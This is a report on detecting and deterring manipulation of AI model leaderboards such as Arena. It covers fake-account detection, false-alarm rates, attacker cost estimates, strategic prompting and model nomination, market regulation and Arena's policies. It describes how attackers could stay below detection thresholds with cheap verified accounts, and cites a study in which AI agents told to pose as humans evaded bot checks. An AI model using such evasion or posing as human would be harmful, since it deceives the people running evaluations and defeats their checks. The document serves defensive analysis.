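In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. About 730,000 of the accounts had been liking Facebook Pages, and Facebook's other defences had missed 555,000 of those. Security staff checked random samples by hand and judged 99% of the Page-liking accounts to be malicious. Such checks can't measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

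Cao and colleagues argue that attackers act in synchrony partly because they have few machines and their customers set deadlines. A dishonest developer might also have a deadline, such as a launch, but could meet it with few accounts active at once. Suppose it divided the 206,000 battles among 522 accounts, the number from the earlier example in which each account voted for the target six times. Each account would start about 395 battles, which would take six and a half hours at one a minute. To finish within a week, the developer would need only about 20 accounts active at a time, far below SynchroTrap's minimum group size of 200. If it had 143 days, it could use one account at a time, so no accounts would act in synchrony.

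The researchers also give a mathematical limit on how many accounts can act on the same object without being detected, but it offers little protection in practice. In their example, which divides a week into hours, the limit is more than 10<sup>49</sup> accounts.

A leaderboard could lower the minimum group size, but it would then flag more honest visitors who happened to be online at the same time, especially during a launch. To avoid this, it would also have to require a link between the accounts that is rarer than being online together.

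### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lets users give a project a star to show appreciation or bookmark it. Many people treat star counts as a measure of popularity, and sellers offer fake stars in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) built a tool called StarScout and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars.

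StarScout looks for two patterns. One is an account that starred a single project, did at most one other thing there on the same day, and was never active again. StarScout counts these accounts only if a project has at least 50 of them. The other pattern, taken from CopyCatch, is a group of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 projects in which each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

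Fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal, so many projects with fake stars never asked for them. To exclude these, StarScout keeps a project only if it meets two conditions. In at least one month, it must have received more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up more than half of its stars that month. Suspected fakes must also make up more than 10% of its stars overall. This reduced the list from 26,254 projects to 18,617, and the suspected stars from 6 million to 3.81 million.

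He et al. tested the tool on a known malware campaign, where it caught 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. They had no list of honest stars, so they couldn't measure false alarms directly. Instead, they checked how many flagged projects had since disappeared from GitHub.

| Pattern | Deleted, all flagged projects | Deleted, projects with a spike in fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that starred one project | 14% | 79% |
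| Accounts acting together | 82% | 91% |
| Either | 70% | 90% |

Only 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars had disappeared. The difference is strong evidence that StarScout finds bad projects, but weaker evidence that all the suspected stars were fake. Many of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software or game cheats, and GitHub may have removed them for copyright violations or malware without considering their stars.

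As the 14% figure suggests, accounts that appear once and never return are poor evidence of fraud by themselves, and many of Arena's voters probably fit that description. Requiring a monthly spike made this pattern much more useful on GitHub, but it would probably help less on Arena, where a launch can bring a spike of genuine first-time voters.

### Rankings where volume is the prize

Fake stars are more like wash trades than fabricated Arena votes are, because each fake star adds to a count. Fake downloads and use do the same on any AI ranking that counts them. A thousand extra downloads raise a model's total regardless of what people think of its answers.

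Some of the suspected buyers of stars are AI projects. When He and colleagues classified a selection of the flagged projects that were still online, 17% were related to AI or language models, the largest category after spam and phishing. The benefit of fake stars seems to be brief. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in its real stars the following month, about a fifth of the increase associated with a 1% rise in real stars. From the third month on, more fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real ones. These are correlations, and a badly run project might both buy stars and fail to attract users.

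A temporary boost can still be worthwhile if it gets a product listed. Mongardini and Mei studied meme coins that major listing sites had removed. They found that promoters had inflated activity to meet the sites' requirements, then used the publicity to profit at buyers' expense. Of the removed coins that promoters exploited this way, 87% had earlier shown signs of artificial growth.

Paid use would most closely resemble trading. Suppose a marketplace ranks AI models by how much customers spend on them and keeps 5% of each payment. A developer could secretly buy $100,000 of its own model's output and get $95,000 back. The ranking would count $100,000 of demand, which would cost the developer $5,000 plus computing. As in a wash trade, the same party would be both buyer and seller and would get most of its money back. Investigators could check whether customers and suppliers share an owner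 and trace payments between them, as researchers did with wallets on Polymarket.

Investigators could also compare volume with something harder to fake, much as regulators might compare trading volume with open interest. For software, one such measure is the number of other projects that depend on it. Of the 738 published software packages that He and colleagues linked to 229 of the flagged projects, 70% had no other package depending on them. Many honest packages have no dependents either, so investigators would need to know the usual percentage for packages of similar age and type.

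The timing tests would need more care with paying customers. A business that uses a model every few minutes is probably running a program, so regular gaps between uses are normal, unlike regular gaps between people's votes on answers. Free downloads leave no payments to trace, and one company may legitimately download the same model thousands of times as it sets up new machines.

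## How many honest voters would be accused, and what would escape?

A test that judges accounts one at a time either flags many honest voters or is easy for an attacker to evade. If it flags an account after seven straight votes for the target model, about 95% of the flagged accounts could belong to honest people. If the limit is 27 straight votes, an attacker could stay below it with 121 accounts, and the phone checks for those accounts might cost less than $40. Some manipulation uses only sincere votes, so no test for dishonest voting can detect it.

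### False alarms among a million accounts

Suppose a million honest accounts have each voted in seven battles that include the target. An attacker spreads the 3,127 fabricated votes from the simulated attack on first place across 447 accounts, or about seven per account. If honest voters pick the target half the time, 1 in 128 of them will pick it all seven times by chance. A test that flags seven straight votes for the target will therefore flag about 7,800 honest accounts along with the attacker's 447, so only about 5% of the flagged accounts will be the attacker's.

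The same calculation works for any test:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{D s}{D s + H f}$$

Here $D$ and $H$ are the numbers of dishonest and honest accounts, $s$ is the fraction of dishonest accounts that the test flags, and $f$ is the fraction of honest accounts that it flags. In the example, the test flags fewer than 1% of honest accounts, but honest accounts outnumber dishonest ones by more than 2,000 to one.

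Deleting every flagged account would distort the ranking more than the attack did. If all the opponents are equally strong, the fabricated votes raise the target by only about 0.15 points, because it already has seven million genuine votes. Deleting the flagged accounts removes about 55,000 honest wins and no honest losses, which leaves the target about 2.7 points too low. Also deleting the accounts that voted against the target all seven times could cancel this bias, but would remove another 7,800 honest voters.

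A stricter limit reduces the false alarms. The table assumes that every honest account has cast enough votes to reach the limit.

| Straight votes that trigger a flag | Honest accounts flagged per million | Accounts the attacker needs to avoid a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7,800 | 522 |
| 10 | 980 | 348 |
| 14 | 61 | 241 |
| 20 | 1 | 165 |
| 27 | 0.007 | 121 |

Raising the limit from 7 to 27 cuts false alarms by a factor of a million, but the attacker then needs fewer than a quarter as many accounts. Keeping the false alarm rate below 1 in 100 million would require the limit of 27. A limit of 26 would be too low, because an honest voter would cast 26 straight votes for the target about once in 67 million tries.

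Few real accounts are active enough for such limits to matter. If 129 models are equally likely to appear, an account needs about 450 battles to meet the target seven times and about 1,700 to meet it 27 times. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that only 115 of 13,383 users in an early set of Arena votes had taken part in 25 or more battles of any kind. A real leaderboard would therefore have far fewer than 7,800 false alarms, but investigators would have too few votes to judge most accounts.

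### Honest voters who vote alike

These figures are based on the assumption that each honest vote is a separate coin toss. The next table keeps the limit at seven votes but uses different assumptions about how honest people vote.

| How honest voters treat the target | Honest accounts flagged per million | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Pick it 33% of the time and often declare ties | 430 | 51% |
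| Pick it 50% of the time | 7,800 | 5% |
| Pick it 58% of the time | 22,000 | 2% |
| Half of them pick it 70% of the time, half 30% | 41,000 | 1% |

Ties make false alarms rarer because a tie breaks the streak, but false alarms are more common when the target is better than its opponents. The 58% is the win rate of Arena's top model against the model in 20th place, as reported in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026).

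In the last row, the target still wins half of all votes, but each voter leans one way or the other, and false alarms are five times as common as they would be if every vote were a coin toss. At a limit of 27 votes, the same split would flag about 33 honest accounts per million, compared with 0.007 for coin tosses.

Arena's voters seem to be divided in this way. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that votes agree much more within a language than across the whole leaderboard. The overall ranking gave the top model only a 0.53 chance of beating the 50th, while rankings for single languages made more decisive predictions. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) compared English, Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts and found that, for some pairs of models, the preferred one depends on the language. People who ask about one specialised task may be just as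 consistent. A nearly even overall result can therefore hide groups with clear and opposite preferences.

Fans, who always vote for the target, are a more extreme case. However high the limit is, the test will flag any fan who votes often enough to reach it. If one honest account in 1,000 belongs to such a fan, the test will flag 1,000 of them per million honest accounts.

Investigators of wash trading have a similar problem with market makers, whose quick buying and selling can look like wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues describe two of the largest traders in the 2012 American presidential election market on Intrade, an earlier prediction market. Both closed more than half of their positions within the same second, but they were profiting from price differences, not trading with themselves. The network method can often clear market makers because their customers hold on to what they buy.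 It can't clear a fan this way, because a vote has no trading partner whose behaviour investigators could check.

Pooling linked accounts makes the test stronger, but it can also make an honest group's shared taste look like fraud. Suppose students at a Hungarian university share a network and ask their questions in Hungarian. They cast 300 votes in battles involving one model, which they sincerely prefer 65% of the time. Arena's overall ratings predict 150 wins, but the model gets 195, which is 5.2 standard deviations above the prediction. If each vote were a coin toss, a total that high would occur about once in 10 million tries. The shared network links the accounts without relying on their votes, as it should, but where the students live explains both the network and the preference. Comparing them with other people who write in Hungarian would clear them, if there were enough such people.

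The rating model is another source of false alarms. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Arena's votes violate the rating model's assumption that each AI model has a single score. Small errors matter little for one account but add up across a large group. If the ratings understate honest support for the target by two percentage points, a linked group of honest voters that cast about 3,400 votes in evenly matched battles would have roughly a 50% chance of failing a test meant to flag 1% of honest groups.

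### The price of staying hidden

The earlier cost formula from Huang, Nasr and colleagues adds up the costs of accounts, actions and learning to recognise the target, and it depends on how many actions each account may take. A detector that flags an account after $k$ straight votes imposes a similar limit, since the attacker can cast only $k-1$ votes for the target from each account:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{V}{k-1} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

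$V$ is the number of votes for the target and $N$ is the number of battles the attacker starts. In the simulated attack on first place, $V$ is 3,127 and $N$ is 206,000.

Accounts are cheap. Many websites text a code to check that a new user has a phone. Services that supply throwaway numbers for these checks typically charge less than 30 American cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Roselyne Min (2025) reported prices as low as 8 cents for Euronews in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*. Both articles describe a University of Cambridge index of these prices. The university says that numbers for use in the United States and Britain cost almost as little as Russian ones, while Japanese and Australian numbers are expensive because of SIM card prices and photo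 ID rules.

At 30 cents each, the 522 accounts needed to avoid the seven-vote limit would cost about $157, and the 121 needed to avoid the 27-vote limit would cost about $36. The lower limit would therefore add only about $120 to the attacker's costs. Each account would cost more if the attacker also needed separate devices and internet connections to stop investigators from linking the accounts.

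Limiting how many battles each account can start would make the attack more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary use of the site, such as the median. If each account could start only four battles in its lifetime, the attack would need 51,500 accounts, or about $15,500 at 30 cents each. But a limit at the median would also restrict nearly half of honest visitors, including the most active voters. They also suggest requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, before each vote. This would add to the attacker's costs because services that solve CAPTCHAs charge for each one.

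Hiring people costs even more. At one battle a minute, 206,000 battles take about 3,430 hours, or $41,000 at $12 an hour. That is still less than the $80,000 profit in the earlier example of a bet on which company would lead the leaderboard.

The wage bill rises further if the hired voters have to hide their preference. Suppose each of them votes honestly in two-thirds of the battles that include the target and always picks it in the rest. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would need about 49 votes from one account in battles that include the target to have an even chance of catching it. But each vote helps the attacker only a third as much, so the attack needs three times as many battles and the wages rise to about $124,000. That is more than the bet would earn, though a developer might still be willing to pay it.

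Detection can therefore make an attack unprofitable even if it catches no one. It helps less on a small leaderboard, where an attack needs fewer votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed which model ranked first on a web development leaderboard by reversing 12 of its 10,501 votes. A real attacker could not choose which votes to reverse, as they did, but if 12 people each altered one vote, no account would show a pattern.

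### AI agents that vote like people

AI agents could bring the cost back down by replacing hired voters. The best evidence comes from online surveys, which also depend on answers from real people. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) told nine AI agents to pose as human and had each complete the same survey 40 times in January and February 2026. They compared the results with answers from 3,242 people.

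Three of the agents used free, downloadable models on a single desktop computer, so each survey cost only the electricity. These agents typically took five to ten minutes. The six that used commercial models cost from 4 cents to $1.81 per survey.

Cloudflare's bot detection, which Arena used in 2024, didn't catch any of the agents. Google's reCAPTCHA caught two commercial agents every time but the three free ones in only 8% to 30% of runs. The free agents' timing was also closer to human timing than the commercial agents' was. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check caught all of them.

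The agents were easiest to detect from their written answers, and the free models' writing was the least human. This is encouraging for leaderboards, because every battle starts with a written prompt. But the survey asked everyone for associations with artificial intelligence, so the human answers covered a narrow range. Arena's visitors write about anything, so an unusual prompt should be harder to recognise there.

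A leaderboard attack would also be a much larger job than a survey. If each battle took five minutes, one computer would need about two years to complete 206,000 of them, so a faster attack would need many computers or a paid service. But the researchers did not train their agents to avoid detection, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Results from other studies differ on how well survey checks work. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that AI agents pass ordinary attention checks about as well as typical participants. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test of a video-based check that 98% of participants from the survey site Prolific passed, while AI agents passed it in 17% of 240 runs.

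Even the video check would produce mostly false alarms if agents were rare. Among a million honest accounts and 447 run by agents, about 20,000 honest accounts and 371 agent accounts would fail, so agents would make up less than 2% of the failures. A leaderboard could reasonably ask anyone who failed to try again, but could not treat a failure as proof of fraud.

Some detectors may miss AI agents because their designers didn't plan for them. Choudhary (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found that detectors that sort visitors into humans and bots classified 35% to 39% of AI agents as human. With a third category for agents, the detectors identified every agent in the benchmark. This result doesn't show whether they would catch an agent whose owner had studied how they work.

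### Sincere votes that still distort a ranking

A developer can also improve a model's rank without dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on their set of about 100,000 Arena votes.

Strategic prompting, the tactic that lifted Reka Core with Hungarian prompts, means asking questions that suit the target model and voting sincerely. Voters don't have to recognise the target, because it wins more often than usual on those questions. When researchers added up to 10,000 battles in each model's best language, models rose by up to 15 places. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian prompts, and Phi-3 Medium from 46th to 32nd with Scots prompts. As few as 500 extra battles changed some ranks.

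These gains are probably overestimated. The researchers chose each model's best language from those with at least 20 battles, then added copies of the battles already on record. If a model had done well in that language partly by luck, the copies repeated that luck 10,000 times, while new questions would have given results closer to its true ability. In their analysis, the models that rose furthest tended to have the fewest battles in their best language, which fits this explanation. But the method doesn't depend on rare languages, since grouping prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics also raised models by up to 14 places.

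An investigator could notice a sudden rise in Croatian prompts. A rise in prompts that need creativity would look much more ordinary.

As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that extra questions in one group don't increase its influence. This could introduce a weakness if the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose a language has 100 of 100,000 votes. If it is one of 40 languages with equal weight, its share of the result rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, and each vote counts 25 times as much. An attacker could then change the ranking with fewer fabricated votes by casting them in that language. Fleisig and colleagues also outline a version of the rating formula in which similar prompts and answers add less and less, but they present it only as theory.

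Strategic nomination works by adding models to the leaderboard. Suppose models A and B have each won 50 of their 100 battles against each other. Model C then joins and loses 60 of 100 battles to A but only 45 of 100 to B, so A now has 110 wins from 200 battles and B has 95. When every pair meets equally often, the rating formula ranks models by total wins, so A moves ahead of B even though every vote is sincere. With ten copies of C that all get the same results, A has 650 wins from 1,100 battles and B has 500. Luck aside, this works only because real preferences can't be captured by one score per model. If they could, C would do equally well against two equally good models.

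Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 19th place to 4th with ten copies of the most helpful model, although most gains were between 1 and 7 places. Combining nomination with prompting raised models by up to 45 places. In the simulation, they could copy any of the 55 models, whereas a developer could enter only its own models or ones that anyone can download.

The simplest defence is to refuse many similar models from the same source. The researchers also tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models, so that a weak model's wins over B would harm B less. The best version cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Even when nobody was cheating, it reversed the order of about 3% of all pairs of models.

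A developer can also enter the same model more than once. Hays and colleagues call the advantage a lottery ticket effect, because each copy gets its own votes and so its own luck. After 1,000 votes, when luck typically moves a rating by about 11 points, the higher-rated of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average. The highest-rated of five would score about 13 points too high, more than the 7-point gap between first and second place.

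Hays and colleagues propose a system called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which developers must rank their own models in advance. If the votes put a developer's models in a different order, those models all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores higher, it keeps its score, and if copy 2 scores higher, both receive copy 1's score. Either way, the developer's best score is the one copy 1 earned, so entering copy 2 doesn't raise it. They prove that the remaining benefit from entering copies shrinks as votes accumulate.

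These defences all change how the leaderboard counts votes or accepts models, without trying to identify dishonest voters. They therefore need no evidence about anyone's intentions and cannot lead to an honest person being accused.

### Testing a detector with planted votes

A leaderboard can measure how much fraud a detector catches by adding simulated dishonest accounts to real voting records and counting how many the detector finds. Sirolly and colleagues describe a 2016 study that tested wash-trade detection this way, by inserting fake wash trades into real orders for seven stocks. If a detector catches every one of 300 simulated accounts, we can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 99% of accounts that behave the same way.

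However, real attackers may behave differently from the planted accounts, and whoever plants the votes chooses what the detector has to find. For example, the likelihood test from Huang, Nasr and colleagues would pass or fail such a trial depending on whether the planted accounts voted at random or copied the published ranking. Fraud that remains in real records is also likely harder to find than a typical planted attack, because it has already got past the leaderboard's existing checks.

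A tougher trial would give a separate team full knowledge of the detector and ask it to raise a model's rank in an offline copy of the leaderboard. Its result would be the number of accounts, battles and dollars the team needed. A detector that caught 95% of accounts would offer little protection if the team could replace each one for 30 cents.

Somebody has to test the live site to find out whether it would notice bought accounts or automated visitors, because offline trials can't show this. In a 2025 experiment described in Small Wars Journal, experimenters bought fake engagement on seven major platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts produced over 100,000 interactions, and the platforms detected few of them. A leaderboard's operators could run the same experiment on their own site without affecting the ranking if they left the planted votes out of the published ratings.

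False alarms are harder to measure, because when a detector flags a real account, the leaderboard may not know whether the voter was honest. It could recruit people it trusts to vote honestly and count how many the detector flags, but it could never recruit enough to check the strictest limits. Confirming a false alarm rate below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million honest accounts with none flagged. For a limit of 27 votes, the leaderboard would have to rely on the coin-toss calculation, which would understate the false alarm rate by a factor of more than 4,000 if voters were split as in the earlier example.

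## Who can see the records and act on an alert?

Regulated exchanges can find out who owns the accounts that trade on them, and the law requires them to look for wash trades. Arena bans dishonest votes in its terms of use but accepts no duty to investigate them. Only Arena could investigate properly, because its public data leaves out most of what an outsider would need.

### How an exchange turns an alert into a case

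In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act bans wash trading in futures, and CME Group can punish it under its own Rule 534. For stocks, FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, requires firms to have procedures to prevent patterns of trades in which one desk or program is both buyer and seller. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation bans trades that give a false impression of supply or demand, and requires exchanges to report suspicious trades to a regulator without delay.

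American futures exchanges must also run automated surveillance. Under CFTC rules, they have to open an investigation once they have a reasonable basis to think someone may have broken the rules, and they should normally finish it within 12 months. Brokers have to verify their customers' identities, so an exchange can trace an account number to a person.

Suppose the software flags two accounts that passed 100 contracts back and forth. The exchange's staff ask the brokers who owns the accounts. If both have the same owner, the staff still have to establish intent, so they compare the times and prices of the orders, ask for messages and question the traders. They may close the case if they find that two of the owner's employees traded independently. Otherwise, at CME Group, the Probable Cause Committee decides whether to bring charges, and a separate panel hears the case or approves a settlement.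 The exchange can impose fines and suspensions, and it can refer a case to the CFTC, which can sue.

Intent is easiest to prove when somebody has described the plan. In 2024 the FBI had a digital token called NexFundAI created, and undercover agents discussed trading services for it with the firm CLS Global. An employee explained on video calls that the firm's program could trade with itself through many wallets. US prosecutors announced in January 2025 that CLS Global had agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $400,000. A statistical test could have flagged the firm's trades, but it couldn't have provided the evidence of intent in the employee's explanation.

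No American or European law appears to deal specifically with votes on AI leaderboards. A developer that advertised a rank it had faked might break the general ban on deceptive advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the buying and selling of fake reviews in 2024, but it is unclear whether a vote between two anonymous answers would count as a review.

The law is stricter if the dishonest voter also bets on the leaderboard. The CFTC oversees regulated prediction markets in the United States, which may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. Someone who fabricated votes to win such a contract could face a manipulation case. The market and Arena would have to share information to match the votes with the bets that profited, because the market has only the betting records and Arena has only the votes.

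### Arena's rules

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* bans manipulating the leaderboard, including through "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes". It also bans registering under a false identity, as well as buying or selling votes, using automated programs and holding more than one account, which are methods an attacker would rely on.

Neither the terms nor the April 2026 policy has a specific rule about developers voting for their own models. The ban on bad-faith votes covers an employee's dishonest votes but apparently not her sincere ones, so Arena has to judge her motive, which it could avoid by barring employees from voting on their company's models.

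Other parts of the ban are vague. Arena doesn't define "excessive", and in its FAQ it invites people to cast as many votes as they like. It is also unclear whether a developer breaks the rules by asking only questions that suit its model and then voting sincerely.

Arena differs most from an exchange in what happens after an alert. Under its terms, Arena "may, but is not obligated to" investigate. It can close accounts, remove content and pass a user's details to the police at its own discretion. It can't make a developer hand over internal messages or payment records in an ordinary review, and without them it would struggle to prove that the developer had arranged the votes.

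### Logins, limits and filters

Arena requires an account for one-to-one chats, comparisons of chosen models, and its image and video sections, though anyone can view the leaderboards. Text battles aren't on that list, so people can apparently vote in them without giving a name or an email address. Registering requires a Google account or a confirmed email address, and Arena rejects temporary addresses. Registered users get higher usage limits, which gives heavy voters a reason to sign up.

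Arena limits how often people can use each model and the site as a whole, partly to prevent automated use, but doesn't say what the limits are. In August 2026, it was testing a replacement that gives each user a daily balance of credits, which text and code battles don't use. Exempting them makes sense for a site that wants votes, but a limit on battles per account is one of the few defences that would make an attack much more expensive. If no other limit applied, 143 accounts each starting a battle every minute could finish the simulated 206,000-battle attack in a day.

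Arena also capped daily votes from each internet address in 2024, according to Zhao and colleagues. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, LMArena acknowledged the threat of attackers with many identities and promised statistical checks and optional logins. Arena has introduced both, but its April 2026 policy doesn't cover logins, bot checks, rate limits or the removal of suspicious votes.

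Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. Exchanges also keep some alert settings private, but the CFTC can inspect their surveillance, and Arena has no equivalent supervisor.

Arena's changelog is the best public record of vote removal. In July 2025, Arena strengthened two filters. One limits how many votes count on the most common prompts, and discards about 10% of all submitted votes. The other affects less than 4% of votes, and removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, for example by asking its name. An attacker who recognises a model by its style would get past the second filter, and could avoid the first by using uncommon prompts.

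The filter for anomalous voters, which Arena added that September, could in principle catch self-dealing. Arena said it was meant to remove votes that are arbitrary and not based on quality. That description fits people who click at random, but a self-dealing voter consistently supports one model. Arena doesn't say in the changelog whether the filter looks for that pattern, how many votes it removed, which models those votes favoured or how often it raises false alarms.

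A month later Arena began removing battles in which a model was paired with itself. The cause was harmless, as Arena had briefly connected to the same model through two routes. These battles resemble self-counterparty matches, but they couldn't have helped the model because each one gave it both a win and a loss.

In March 2026, the video leaderboards limited voting on each pair of videos to the person who wrote the prompt, which probably did more to prevent cheating. Members of a public chat server had been able to vote on videos that other people requested, so a group of supporters could all have voted on the same pair.

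Arena can also discard every vote from a particular period, which would be useful after a confirmed attack. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason in the changelog, and there is no sign that the earlier votes were dishonest.

### Removing a model

Under the April 2026 policy, Arena will remove a model from the leaderboard for several reasons, for example if the developer withdraws access within 30 days or if the public version differs from the one voters tested. None of the reasons concerns fabricated votes, so it is unclear whether a developer caught cheating would lose its ranking or only the fake votes.

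Arena has acted publicly against a misleading entry before. In 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public version lacked the lively, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. Arena released more than 2,000 battles as evidence and tightened its rules. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

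In that case, anyone could compare the two versions and see the problem. If Meta had fabricated votes instead, most of the evidence would have been in records that only Arena holds.

### What outsiders can check

Arena has released several sets of votes that include different information. The set that Zhao and colleagues used has about 55,000 votes with prompts, answers and model names, but nothing to identify the voters. The 1.67 million votes that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used could be sorted by user. Singh and colleagues took about 1.9 million public votes, which had dates but no prompts, and combined them with a smaller set that had both. The table shows which tests each kind of record allows.

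| Record | Public? | What it lets an investigator test |
|---|---|---|
| Models and result | Yes | How much each vote affects the ratings |
| Date of the vote | In some sets | Whether a model's win rate rose during a burst |
| Prompt and answers | In some sets | Whether voters reused rare prompts, and how others voted on similar questions |
| Anonymous voter number | In some sets | Whether one account's choices look honest |
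| Internet address, device and account creation time | No | Whether one party controls several accounts |
| Abandoned battles and pairing odds | No | Whether an account votes only when one model appears |

The two kinds of record that outsiders lack matter most. Without them, an outsider can't link accounts except through their votes, or tell a patient attacker from a voter who was often shown the same model by chance.

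In its older policy, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce it. In the April 2026 policy, it promises only "a fraction" of the data, though it also says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data". With a fraction, people can check that the rating formula works as described, but they can't reproduce the current ranking exactly or find out which votes Arena removed. Even the earlier promise covered only model names and results.

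A partial release also weakens the tests. Suppose Arena published a random tenth of its votes, with voter numbers. An attacker who cast six votes for the target from each of 522 accounts would have an average of 0.6 votes per account in the sample, and the chance of seeing all six votes from a given account would be one in a million. No test of single accounts would work. In the earlier example of a burst with 200 fabricated votes, the excess would shrink from 3.3 standard deviations to about 1.

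Outsiders could still detect the attack from a small sample if they knew which accounts belonged together. The sample would include about 313 of the attacker's 3,127 votes, all for the target. In evenly matched battles, that is nearly 18 standard deviations above the number expected from honest voters.

On Polymarket, outsiders had much better evidence, because Sirolly and colleagues could trace every trade and transfer without the company's help. But they had no names and no power to punish anyone, so they could only publish their findings and leave it to Polymarket to act. On a traditional exchange, the public sees almost nothing about individual accounts, but a regulator can see everything.

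Arena can't publish votes as openly as Polymarket publishes trades, because releasing internet addresses alongside people's questions would expose its users. It removes identifying details from its public data for this reason. More detailed vote data would also help attackers, who can use it to calculate which votes would move a model furthest on the leaderboard. Arena could instead publish how many votes it removed for each model and which filter removed them, or let an independent auditor examine the full records in confidence.

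### Who pays for the rankings

Arena's customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks, and according to IT之家 its annualised revenue more than tripled between January and June 2026. Some of its investors also have a stake in the results. Lightspeed, which has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, jointly led Arena's October funding round.

If Arena found that a large customer had faked votes, it could lose that customer by announcing it. It could instead remove the votes quietly and keep both the ranking and the contract. There is no public evidence that Arena has done this, or that anyone has bought a better score. But Arena's FAQ names AI labs as customers without explaining how it keeps sales separate from the rankings, so customers and voters have to trust Arena's judgment.

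Arena also has a strong commercial reason to be honest. When it announced the funding, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI, and it would have little to offer customers if people thought its scores could be bought. A scandal that outsiders uncovered would probably cost Arena far more than losing one customer.

Exchanges have a similar conflict of interest, since they earn fees on trading volume, including fake volume. Regulators require exchanges to investigate and check whether they did, rather than relying on their concern for their reputation. Concern for its reputation gives Arena a reason to act on fraud only to the extent that someone else might discover it, and Arena's limited data releases make discovery less likely.

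### The dispute over private testing

The best-known criticism of Arena is about how it treats developers, not about fabricated votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues argued that Arena let a few large companies test many unreleased models in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The researchers from Cohere disclosed that Cohere, which competes with those companies, had also entered models.

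Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues write that Cohere had done no private testing before it entered variants for their study, so Cohere's count reflects the research as well as ordinary development.

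The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains by choosing its best result. Arena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it falls to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, with the luckiest of 50 identical models scoring about 14 points too high after 3,000 votes each. After 1,000 votes, the minimum in the current policy, it would score about 25 points too high, which is almost the whole gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard. New votes would reduce this error, but the developer may announce the model's launch before they arrive.

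Private tests would also suit a developer that wanted to fabricate votes, because the model has few genuine votes then. Twenty fabricated wins lift a model with 1,000 votes by about 7 points, but they would add only 0.7 points once it had 10,000 votes. The developer would therefore benefit mainly around the launch unless it kept fabricating votes.

Arena has reduced this risk somewhat. In its reply to the paper, it offered to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. In September 2025 it introduced a broader "preliminary" label, which applies to every model tested anonymously before release. Readers can see from the label that a launch score may change, but not whether anyone has manipulated it.

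Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by publishing every private result permanently and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing the results would also let outsiders look for self-dealing by comparing a model's results before and after release. Under the current policy, only Arena and the developer can make that comparison.
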